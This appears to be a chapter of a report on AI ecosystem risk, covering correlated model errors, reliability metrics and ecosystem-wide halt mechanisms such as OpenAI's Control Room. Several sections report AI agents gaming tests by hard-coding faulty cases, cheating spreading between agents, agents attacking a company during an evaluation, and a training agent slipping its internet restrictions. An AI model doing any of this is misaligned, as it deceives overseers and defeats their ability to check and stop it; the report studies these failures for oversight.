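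When two models both answered a question incorrectly on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have more options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. When the wrong answers match, a user who compares them will see agreement and may take it for confirmation. These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often models fail together.

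When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even if their makers and architectures differed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who bought both to get diversity would have gained almost no diversity. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

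The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers would attract even quite different models. Tieman and Markou (2026) correct for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they use the other models to estimate how strongly each question draws models towards the same wrong answer, then examine what predicts the remaining shared failures.

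Their predictor comes from data compression. Each model answered 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. If a program can compress two answers together into little more space than one of them needs alone, the answers must have patterns in common. For texts x and y, with C standing for compressed size, the distance between them is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] ÷ max(C(x), C(y))

Two texts can also look alike just because they use the same characters equally often. Tieman and Markou therefore scrambled the characters, measured the distance again, and removed the part of the original distance that the scrambled texts could explain. They interpret the remainder as a sign of how differently two models produce their text.

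Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared fewer failures across ten benchmarks, after controlling for how capable the models were and how similar their answers were in meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), on a scale where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly distinguishable from zero on only four. The average score for shared failure was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, among the most different. Difference in meaning did not predict fewer shared failures, so two assistants that phrase their advice differently and make different points may still fail in the same cases.

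The relationship is modest, and Tieman and Markou only observed existing models in pairs. They did not test whether a bank that chose three very different models would have fewer joint failures. They also studied models without the tools, memory and instructions that turn them into agents, any of which could make agents more or less alike.

### The case for relying on one model

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, find most of the usual objections to monoculture weak, though much of the literature assumes it is harmful. The best-known objection is that if all employers use the same algorithm, a person it rejects will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is fixed, so the number of people without one is fixed too. When one company hires the top candidate, the next has to choose someone else, so a runner-up gets the job.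 With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of ending up jobless, whether or not the two companies share a ranking.

This seems to conflict with another result from Kim and colleagues, who simulated employers using language models to rank real CVs. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, each using a model chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas random rankings would have left out only about 0.3%. Some of those 20% may have been poor candidates on whom the models rightly agreed. Hedden and Raghavan would also say interviews are the wrong thing to count, because an extra interview seldom helps an applicant unless it changes who gets the job.

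They also reject the objection that a single algorithm deprives people of the chance to improve their prospects, or makes the system too easy to game, because it could make either problem better or worse. They think monoculture even has an advantage, since discrimination is easier to find and correct when one algorithm's ranking determines the outcome. Other faults are easier to find and correct for the same reason. If Google corrects an error in Gemini, both Starling and Huntington can benefit.

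Two concerns about relying on a shared algorithm remain partly valid. First, several independent algorithms bring more information to a decision than one algorithm of the same quality. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, separate rankings therefore led to better hires than a single ordinary one. Second, a shared system may stop trying options that did badly at first. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a population that pools its experience and always chooses the option with the best record is more likely to miss the better of two options than a population divided into separate groups. Combining the separate algorithms into an "ensemble" removes most of these disadvantages, and the ensemble led to the best hires in the simulations, but they acknowledge that building one may not be practical.

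Their defence is convincing for hiring, and they extend it to loans and college places, which are also roughly fixed in number. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work and do not analyse simultaneous failure. Fraud detection has no equivalent of the runner-up who gets the job when another applicant is rejected. If three banks rely on a model that cannot recognise a new kind of scam, all three miss it, and no other customer gains what the victims lose. A patient who seeks a second opinion from a doctor using the same diagnostic model may also receive the same mistake twice. No fixed number of places limits the harm in these cases, so the arithmetic of shared causes applies in full.

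### Cheating that spreads between agents

So far the models have failed alike without influencing one another, but agents that work together can also pick up behaviour from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that cheat on a task to pass an automated check. The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, counted by working session, so an agent that took part in several rounds counts several times. Vaid wrote down the experiments' designs and predictions in advance.

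Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so a correct program would fail it. Agents had instructions not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer only for that input.

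Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's submissions, 94% cheated once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked "rejected", 34% still cheated. A single sentence could also lead agents to cheat without an example to copy. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

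For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on the same OpenAI model. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours but wasn't told whether it had been accepted. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters among the remaining agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

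Those results come from one programming problem. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so a planted cheater does not always lead others to cheat. The effect also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, whereas seeing a single accepted cheat raised one OpenAI model's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but a fresh agent that received only their notes cheated little more than usual.

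Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this behaviour. The experiments support that conclusion well, because the model and the rule against cheating stayed the same while the agents' view of their teammates' work changed. A developer who tested the OpenAI model alone would have recorded a cheating rate of 7%, which is a poor guide to how the model behaves in a team whose records include an accepted cheat.

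### From laboratory networks to deployed ones

Vaid's networks differ from most workplaces in ways that favour cheating. Every honest program failed a test, and agents cheated more often after seeing honest teammates fail, even when they could see no cheating. Each network also ran on a single model, so every agent had the same weakness. In a network that included agents like Claude Opus 5.5, the cheating might stop in some places.

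Other differences point the opposite way. Agents at a software company may share a code repository or a common memory, so one bad example could reach far more than six neighbours. Cheating can also start without an experimenter introducing it. The technology site tbreak describes a group of AI agents that were proving mathematical statements when one found a way to fool the automatic grader. The group had solved 37 problems honestly, then cleared the remaining 34 in 27 minutes as the trick spread through a shared library. About 24% of the agents objected by warning others, filing complaints or auditing the false proofs, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

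Some evidence comes from outside such experiments. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation discusses the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. In some of their written reasoning, the agents cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that it is unclear how strongly their peers influenced them. The agents probably found their shared message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for the evaluation and used models that refused fewer hacking requests, so the incident is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

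Anderson also cites research by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread of bad behaviour between agents easy to limit at present, while noting that realistic spread may be hard to simulate. In Vaid's networks, cheating after three rounds was 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, instead of 30%. In smaller teams, though, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat was already recorded as accepted. Vaid therefore suggests that a system should accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should reach the team before the work is accepted.

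Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family. This is sensible, but the findings on correlated errors suggest that a different brand name is weak evidence that a model makes different mistakes. Judging how far a bad example could spread in practice requires knowing which agents can read each other's work and which models they run on. The largest existing map of the AI supply chain, by Cen and colleagues, records dealings between organisations, so it shows neither.

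## How is reliability measured?

To judge whether failures coincide or spread across an ecosystem, evaluators first have to measure how often each system fails. Most tests of AI agents report average accuracy, the share of tasks that an agent completes. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task on each attempt has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. A customer who relied on such an agent to pay the rent every month would probably see at least one payment fail within a year.

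An average of 90% can also describe a much more manageable agent that always completes nine kinds of task and always fails at a tenth kind. Its users can learn which task to do themselves. Real agents fall in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the non-profit evaluator METR, gives the example of an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

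### Four dimensions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) uses twelve measures of reliability, each running from 0 to 1. It groups them under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four concerns that the paper identifies across safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. For outcomes, if p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the task scores

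(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five attempts, five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give only 0.04. No successes also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Suppose two agents both have an accuracy of 60%. If one completes six tasks out of ten every time and never completes the other four, it scores 1. If the other succeeds in three attempts out of five on every task, it scores 0.04. Five attempts make a rough measure, though. An agent whose results were pure coin tosses would score 0.2 on average, not zero, because short runs of tosses often come out lopsided.

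Rabanser and colleagues also compare the actions an agent takes on each attempt, their order, and the cost of the attempt. They accept that variation is sometimes welcome, such as in a brainstorming tool, and suggest that users leave out the measures that don't suit their purpose.

Robustness is how well an agent's performance holds up when conditions change. The researchers make tools fail, change the data format or reword the instructions, then divide the agent's accuracy under the disturbance by its normal accuracy. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% when users phrase their requests differently scores 0.9.

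Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. It requires calibration, which means that the agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence, and discrimination, which means that it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score combines the two. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence scores 0.79, because it is perfectly calibrated but its confidence doesn't show which results to check. If it reported 95% confidence when it succeeded and 30% when it failed, it would score 0.97.

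Safety here has the narrow meaning of limited damage when an agent breaks a rule, such as changing a booking without permission or charging the wrong amount. The score is

1 − (probability of a violation × expected severity of a violation)

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 1 − (0.04 × 0.25), or 0.99. So does an agent that commits serious violations in 1% of tasks, although most customers would much prefer the first kind of mistake. Anyone using the score should therefore look at frequency and severity separately, which Rabanser and colleagues also report.

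The overall reliability score leaves out safety and is the plain average of the other three dimensions. If safety counted as a fourth equal part, an agent that did serious harm in 1% of its tasks would lose only a quarter of a percentage point from its score. Any decline in safety instead counts as a breach of a hard limit, which good results elsewhere cannot offset. Even a perfect safety score would not rule out the earlier phone-scam example, because the assistant breaks no rule in it.

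### What two years of new models changed

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. The researchers kept 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times, then faced reworded instructions, changed data formats and tools that failed with a probability of 20%.

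Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke far fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most models coped well with failing tools and altered formats but, oddly, many still had trouble when a request was worded differently. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones.

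The consistency measure penalises some kinds of progress. If a model improves from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time, its true consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between attempts. Neither explanation accounts for the weak results on discrimination, which are more worrying for a deployer who wants to send only doubtful cases to a human.

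The study was also limited by its use of a single software set-up for each benchmark and an AI model to judge violations. Where possible, the researchers turned off the setting that adds randomness to a model's choice of words, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested.

### Newer tests of consistency

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measures reliability by how consistently a model is right, so a model earns no credit for failing consistently. The paper tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to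 86%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

Most of that fall could arise simply because four answers must all be correct. If four independent answers each have a 97% chance of being correct, all four will be correct only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than a random selection would be, because each original question was included only if at least one of five models got it wrong in mid-2026. The exam is therefore better for finding weak spots than for estimating how often a model gets everyday questions wrong.

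Developers have begun to report results of this kind. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI's newest model took a test of spreadsheet and report analysis and answered 62.5% of the questions correctly all five times it attempted them. That figure would fit either a model with a 91% chance of success on every question in every attempt or one that always answers the same 62.5% of the questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong. A deployer would need the results for each question to know which description is more accurate.

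### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled human needs. It fits a curve relating task length to the model's success rate, and the length at which the curve predicts 50% success is the model's 50% time horizon. On METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

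A business that needs a task done properly will care more about a higher success rate, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required rate rises. In late 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. At 80%, the horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR has since corrected an error in its method, so the exact figures may be out of date.

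Even an 80% success rate is far below what most people would accept from a payment system. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If success depends on the logarithm of task length, extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is unreliable because a curve fitted around 50% provides little information about rare failures. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

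The estimates also become unstable when a model can solve nearly every task in the test. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's November update added much longer tasks.

### How many trials would show that a failure is rare?

If an agent fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p needs enough clean trials to bring this chance down to 5%. For small values of p, that takes about

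n = 3 ÷ p

trials, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Showing that failures occur less than once in 100 attempts takes about 300 clean trials. For once in 10,000, it takes about 30,000, and a single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 47,000.

These numbers are large compared with existing tests. Five attempts at each of the 26 τ-bench tasks make 130 trials, and even if all of them succeeded, they would show only that the failure rate is below about 2.3%. A bank's assistant that handled a million requests a day and failed on one in 10,000 would make 100 mistakes a day. Demonstrating aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours in this way would take three billion hours without such a failure.

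The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Repeating the same 26 requests a thousand times would mostly show how an agent handles those requests, and would miss any flaw that only other requests trigger. Engineers can find rare failures sooner by testing under harsher conditions, such as corrupted inputs or unusually heavy use. But the failure rate under those conditions doesn't translate directly into a rate for ordinary use.

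### Why test results go out of date

Evidence of reliability applies only to the configuration that was tested. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that after any change to a model, its instructions, its tools or its workflow, engineers should document the change and retest whatever it affects. Suppose a bank tests an assistant on 1,000 requests a day, aiming for 30,000 trials without a failure, and the developer updates the model on the twentieth day. The first 20,000 trials were of the old version. Some of that evidence surely still counts if the update was small, but the trials cannot show how much. The problem is worse with agents that keep memories or change their own configuration, because their behavior can change without any update from the developer.

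Test tasks may also differ from the work people want done. METR mostly uses self-contained software tasks that a computer can grade, whereas real jobs often depend on colleagues, unwritten knowledge and changing goals. Some of METR's newer tasks require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A reader might expect higher rates given METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released eight months earlier.

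Naam concludes from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it are badly misleading about real work. He is right that agents manage shorter tasks in real work than the chart suggests, but part of the gap may come from how METR and OpenAI count hours. METR times people who are new to a project, who need longer than experienced staff. OpenAI's agents also improved quickly, from only 23% success on the two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Deployers would do best to test an agent on a sample of their own work.

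### What is missing at the scale of an ecosystem

All these tests measure models or agents, and an ecosystem can fail in ways none of them would record. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, a technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong although no component seems to have failed. They also cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation between agents led to more breaches of authorisation, even when the agents completed more of their tasks.

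Service outages are a more ordinary gap in how reliability is measured. Kelly and colleagues exclude them from their definition of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues measure how well an agent handles tool failures, but at a failure rate they chose. The effect of real outages depends on how many services a product needs at once. If a bank's assistant requires a cloud service, a model and a payment system, each available 99.9% of the time, and their outages are independent, all three are available at the same time about 99.7% of the time. The assistant is then down for about 26 hours a year, compared with just under nine for each service it relies on.

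Incident reports are hard to interpret without knowing how much people used the systems. Suppose one bank's AI assistant makes 10 wrong payments out of 20,000, and another's makes 40 out of 400,000. The second bank reports more errors, but its error rate is lower, at 1 per 10,000 payments compared with 5 per 10,000. Pan and colleagues point out that AI incident records rarely include usage data, and propose registries that publish how many systems are in use and how many hours they run or how many tool calls they make.

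Average availability also doesn't reflect dependence on a single provider. Suppose 100 banks each have an assistant that is down 1% of the time. If the outages are unrelated, about one assistant is down at any moment. If all the banks rely on one provider, every assistant could be down together for more than three days a year. Average availability is 99% in both cases, but only the second would overwhelm call centres across the country at once.

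To tell these situations apart, a public body would need at least three kinds of record:

- **Outages:** when each began and ended, where it started and which services it stopped.
- **Incidents:** how serious each was, which version of the model was involved, and how many tasks the system handled over the same period.
- **Dependence:** which model and cloud each deployer uses, how much of its work relies on them, and whether it has tested a substitute.

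No single company holds all of this information, so a regulator would need common identifiers for services and model versions to combine companies' records. It could then estimate what share of all assistants would stop working if the largest provider failed, counting only substitutes that deployers had tested.

### Would more capable models make these measures redundant?

As long as models make mistakes, two models with the same accuracy can need very different safeguards, depending on whether their failures are easy to anticipate. Some people think better models will make separate measures of reliability unnecessary, since a model that never made a mistake would be perfectly consistent and could report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for perfect accuracy, but reply that today's models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

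Capability seems to improve reliability. The most capable models in that study broke the fewest rules, and models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. If this continues, the questions that models now get wrong may soon be of little use as a test.

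People give more capable agents longer jobs and check them less. An agent that completes each step correctly 99.9% of the time would finish a job of 1,000 independent steps without an error only 37% of the time. The agent may recover from some errors, so this figure understates how often it would complete the job, but longer jobs still require each step to be more reliable. Rarer failures are also harder to measure. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 100 times as many failure-free trials as demonstrating a rate of one in 100.

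The argument from capability is even weaker for the ecosystem. A more accurate model does not keep a data centre running or give a bank a second supplier. If its accuracy wins the model most of the market, more banks will lose their assistants in the same outage.

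## How could control over a whole ecosystem be measured?

An operator can know how often an AI system fails without knowing whether anyone could stop it in time. Engineers can test this for a single system by sending a stop command and watching what happens. The ISO/IEC specification TS 8200 provides the vocabulary for such a test. Its two conditions, observability and the ability to carry out instructions, become much harder to check when thousands of organisations and private users run the agents.

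### Testing control over one system

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its staff can freeze the payments its AI assistant makes. The assistant has several control points, such as a switch for outgoing transfers, a command that cancels one payment and a setting that limits amounts. ISO/IEC use "span of control" for the subset of control points that serve a particular purpose. A span can easily be too narrow. If the switch stops only immediate transfers, the staff will think they have frozen all payments, but those scheduled for tomorrow will still go out.

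In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. This need not change what the system is doing. At the bank, a transfer happens when the night shift relieves the day shift, or when a person takes over from an automatic fraud monitor. ISO/IEC warn that uncertainty can arise on both sides of a handover. For example, each shift may believe the other is watching the switch.

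The cost of control includes the time, energy and other resources an intervention uses, and its effects on the outside world. Freezing every payment for an hour takes almost no computing power, but it may cause some customers to miss rent payments. ISO/IEC estimate the cost of a handover separately.

They call control effective if it works as intended, uses the correct span and has acceptable side effects. A freeze that stops a fraud but also blocks hospital payments might fail this test. They also note that some side effects are irreversible, so returning a system to its earlier state may not restore its surroundings.

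ISO/IEC provide for both functional and non-functional tests of controllability. In software engineering generally, a functional test checks whether a feature does what it should, and a non-functional test checks how well it does it, such as how fast or under how much load. A functional test of the freeze might send the command halfway through a payment and check that the money is in one account or the other. A non-functional test might time the same command on payday, when the system is busiest.

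### What changes with many operators

An ecosystem might have, in place of the bank's assistant, a million agents that belong to banks, shops, software firms and private users. The control points still exist, but different parties hold them. A developer can withdraw a model from its servers, a cloud provider can cut off computing power, an operator can shut down its own agents, and a bank can refuse agents' payments. The span of control is then the set of agents that these parties can reach between them, and none of them knows its size in advance.

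Transfer of control in an ecosystem involves several parties in sequence. Even where a law lets a public body order a halt, the order may have to pass from that body to a developer, then to the developer's business customers, and then to the agents. Each handover takes time and may fail. Agents also delegate work to other agents, so stopping one may leave another running on a different company's servers. Some agents keep running after the user session that authorised them ends, and it may then be unclear who holds their control points.

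Control also becomes more disruptive. If a hundred banks build their assistants on one model and one assistant is faulty, withdrawing the model also stops the other 99, which may have been working well. An order limited to the faulty agents would do less damage, but someone would first have to identify them.

Some companies sell tools that combine several of these control points. Techzine's *ServiceNow moves beyond control tower to govern and kill enterprise AI* (2026) describes a product that is meant to find a company's AI systems across Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds and shut down agents that exceed their permissions. Monitoring the agents while they run requires support from their hosting environment or changes to the application's code. The product could give one large company something like a console for its own agents, but not for those of its suppliers and customers.

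### Five possible measures

No standards body has adopted a set of measures for control over an ecosystem. The set proposed below adapts ISO/IEC's terms and current practice with agents. Some organisations already use parts of it internally.

| Measure | What to count | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Share of active agents that someone can link to a responsible operator | Identifying agents is recommended practice; the share is a proposed measure |
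| Time to detection | Time from the first harmful action to the alert | Established in security work within organisations; proposed across them |
| Time to halt | Time from the decision to stop to the agent's last action | OpenAI reports it for its research jobs; proposed across operators |
| Reach | Share of traceable agents that receive a halt order, and the share of those that stop | Proposed |
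| Reversibility | Share of the harm that someone can undo within a set time | Undoing agents' actions is recommended practice; the share is a proposed measure |

Traceability is hard to measure because the agents that nobody can trace are also the hardest to count. The method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake could help. Suppose one survey of internet traffic finds 10,000 agents and a second, independent survey finds 8,000, of which 2,000 were also in the first. Since the first survey found a quarter of the agents in the second, it probably found about a quarter of all agents, so the total is roughly 40,000. This estimate will be too low if some agents are good at avoiding both surveys, as agents run by criminals probably would be.

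Reach would be easier to test. An organiser could run a drill by picking 1,000 registered agents at random, sending their operators a practice order to stop them and counting how many agents stop. If 94% did, the true figure for all registered agents would probably be within about 1.5 percentage points of that. Operators who knew the date would prepare, so surprise drills would give better evidence. This kind of drill could not include unregistered agents.

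Some agent actions are easier to reverse than others. A bank can often correct a transfer between two of its own accounts within minutes, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a customer list that an agent has published. Counting actions would treat these as equal, so the measure should weight each action by the harm it does. That requires judging what counts as harm and how severe it is.

### Identifying agents and recording what they do

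The 2026 Singapore Consensus's companion report on managing the risks of agents draws on the practices of American and Chinese developers. One of its ten principles is traceable identity, which means that each agent has a verifiable identifier and non-transferable credentials limited in scope and time. Others can then check who they are dealing with, attribute an action afterwards and find someone who can intervene.

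Several companies already offer parts of this. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests, so a site can check that a request came from the agent. Google Cloud ties each agent's credentials to the environment where it runs, which makes stolen credentials useless elsewhere. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where anyone could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and certification.

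A valid signature from ChatGPT's agent shows which product sent a request, but not necessarily which customer asked for it. Researchers therefore want agents to carry proof that they act on behalf of a particular person with particular permissions, instead of logging in as that person. Lasting identities are harder to give to agents that exist for only a few minutes, which some systems constantly create and destroy as they divide up a task. These agents need temporary credentials that can still be traced to whoever started the task.

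The Consensus finds more agreement on identifying agents than on detecting or correcting what they do. Even on identification, compliance is uneven. Some popular agent systems ignore norms such as "robots.txt", a file that lists the pages a website's owner wants automated visitors to avoid. The file does not block anyone. Voluntary identification has a similar weakness, since operators with something to hide have the least reason to take part.

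Telemetry, the data a system sends out about its own operation, is also at an early stage. The OpenTelemetry project is developing common terms for recording agents' actions, which would let investigators combine logs from different vendors. For now, most monitoring tools work within single systems. If a customer's shopping agent deals with a shop's sales agent and an order goes wrong, each side may hold only part of the record. The logs can also contain private data, so pooling them would create a new target for thieves.

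Another of the ten principles, interruptibility, requires that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent cannot tamper with these controls. Singapore's media and technology regulator recommends running the stop mechanism separately from the agent. IBM proposes a "containment ladder" that starts with slowing an agent's use of tools and ends with a permanent shutdown. Google Cloud suggests grouping an agent's actions so that staff can undo a whole group at once. These designs are sensible, but each assumes one organisation runs the agent or its surroundings.

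### A million agents and one halt order

The following figures are invented for illustration. A million agents are running when an authority decides that all of them must stop. It can trace 90% to an operator. The order reaches 95% of the traceable agents, and 99% of those it reaches stop. The number that stop is

1,000,000 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 846,450

and the remaining 153,550, or about 154,000, keep running. Of these, 100,000 are untraceable, 45,000 are traceable but do not receive the order, and 8,550 receive it and carry on.

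Almost one agent in six is still active, even though each of the three percentages would look good on its own. Companies that advertise better off-switches are improving the step that already works best in this example, which is getting agents to obey the orders they receive. Making every agent obey would stop another 8,550, whereas raising traceability from 90% to 95% would stop about 47,000.

Averages like these can greatly overstate how many agents an authority could stop in an emergency. Suppose the order concerns 1,000 agents in a fraud scheme whose operators have hidden their identities, so investigators can trace only 20%. With the other percentages unchanged, 188 agents stop and 812 continue. An authority should measure reach separately for different kinds of agent, including those whose operators hide their identities.

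But if the million agents all depend on a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can stop the model's output to all of them without tracing a single operator. Halting agents this way is quicker and more complete than going through their operators, but the same dependence means that one supplier's failure can stop a hundred banks' assistants at once.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

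On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a system of this kind for its own research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers all work in which researchers run models, including training and evaluation, and stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Each research job first gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the software that runs the model, and the software checks with Control Room before responding. If a person or a monitoring system has ended the job, the software refuses the request. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests, and that OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

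OpenAI put the check there because researchers constantly write and change the code for their own jobs, whereas only a few pieces of software run the models. A job with faulty code therefore cannot bypass the order. The company also searches continually for model software that runs without the check, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. In ISO/IEC's terms, OpenAI has placed a single control point within the span of every research job.

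If Control Room breaks down, model output stops until it works again. This is reasonable for research, where a lost afternoon costs money but seldom hurts anyone outside the company. If the same rule applied to every bank, hospital and power company that uses AI, one breakdown of the halt system would stop AI at all of them at once. A public version would need a different rule for each service, and probably a way for essential services to continue without AI.

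The halt is also limited within OpenAI, because it covers only research. The company uses separate procedures to withdraw the models it serves to customers. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the rest of a research job may continue after the model's output stops. For example, an ordinary program that an agent has already started might keep running. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published how often it uses the halt or how often false alarms trigger it.

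False alarms would matter much more across an ecosystem. Suppose 100 of a million agents are misbehaving, and a monitor catches 95% of those but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful agents and about 1,000 harmless ones. If each flag triggered an automatic halt, only about one halt in 12 would be justified. Human review would prevent many of these mistakes but would delay every halt.

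Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike have also developed kill switches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. If each company's switch covers only its own systems or customers, an authority facing a problem that involves several companies would still have to contact each one.

### Detection and decision take longer than stopping

The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, so they exclude any delay before it. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced the system, an agent in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky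 AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

The run therefore lasted up to two hours and 48 minutes from the start of the incident, most of it after somebody had seen the alert. If an automatic halt had followed the alert directly, the run would have ended in under 16 minutes. A 35-second halt might have made little difference if people had taken just as long to decide. OpenAI had already set itself a limit in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) provides for a pause when staff cannot clear a flagged activity within 30 minutes. If that limit applied to the September run, staff took about five times as long as it allows.

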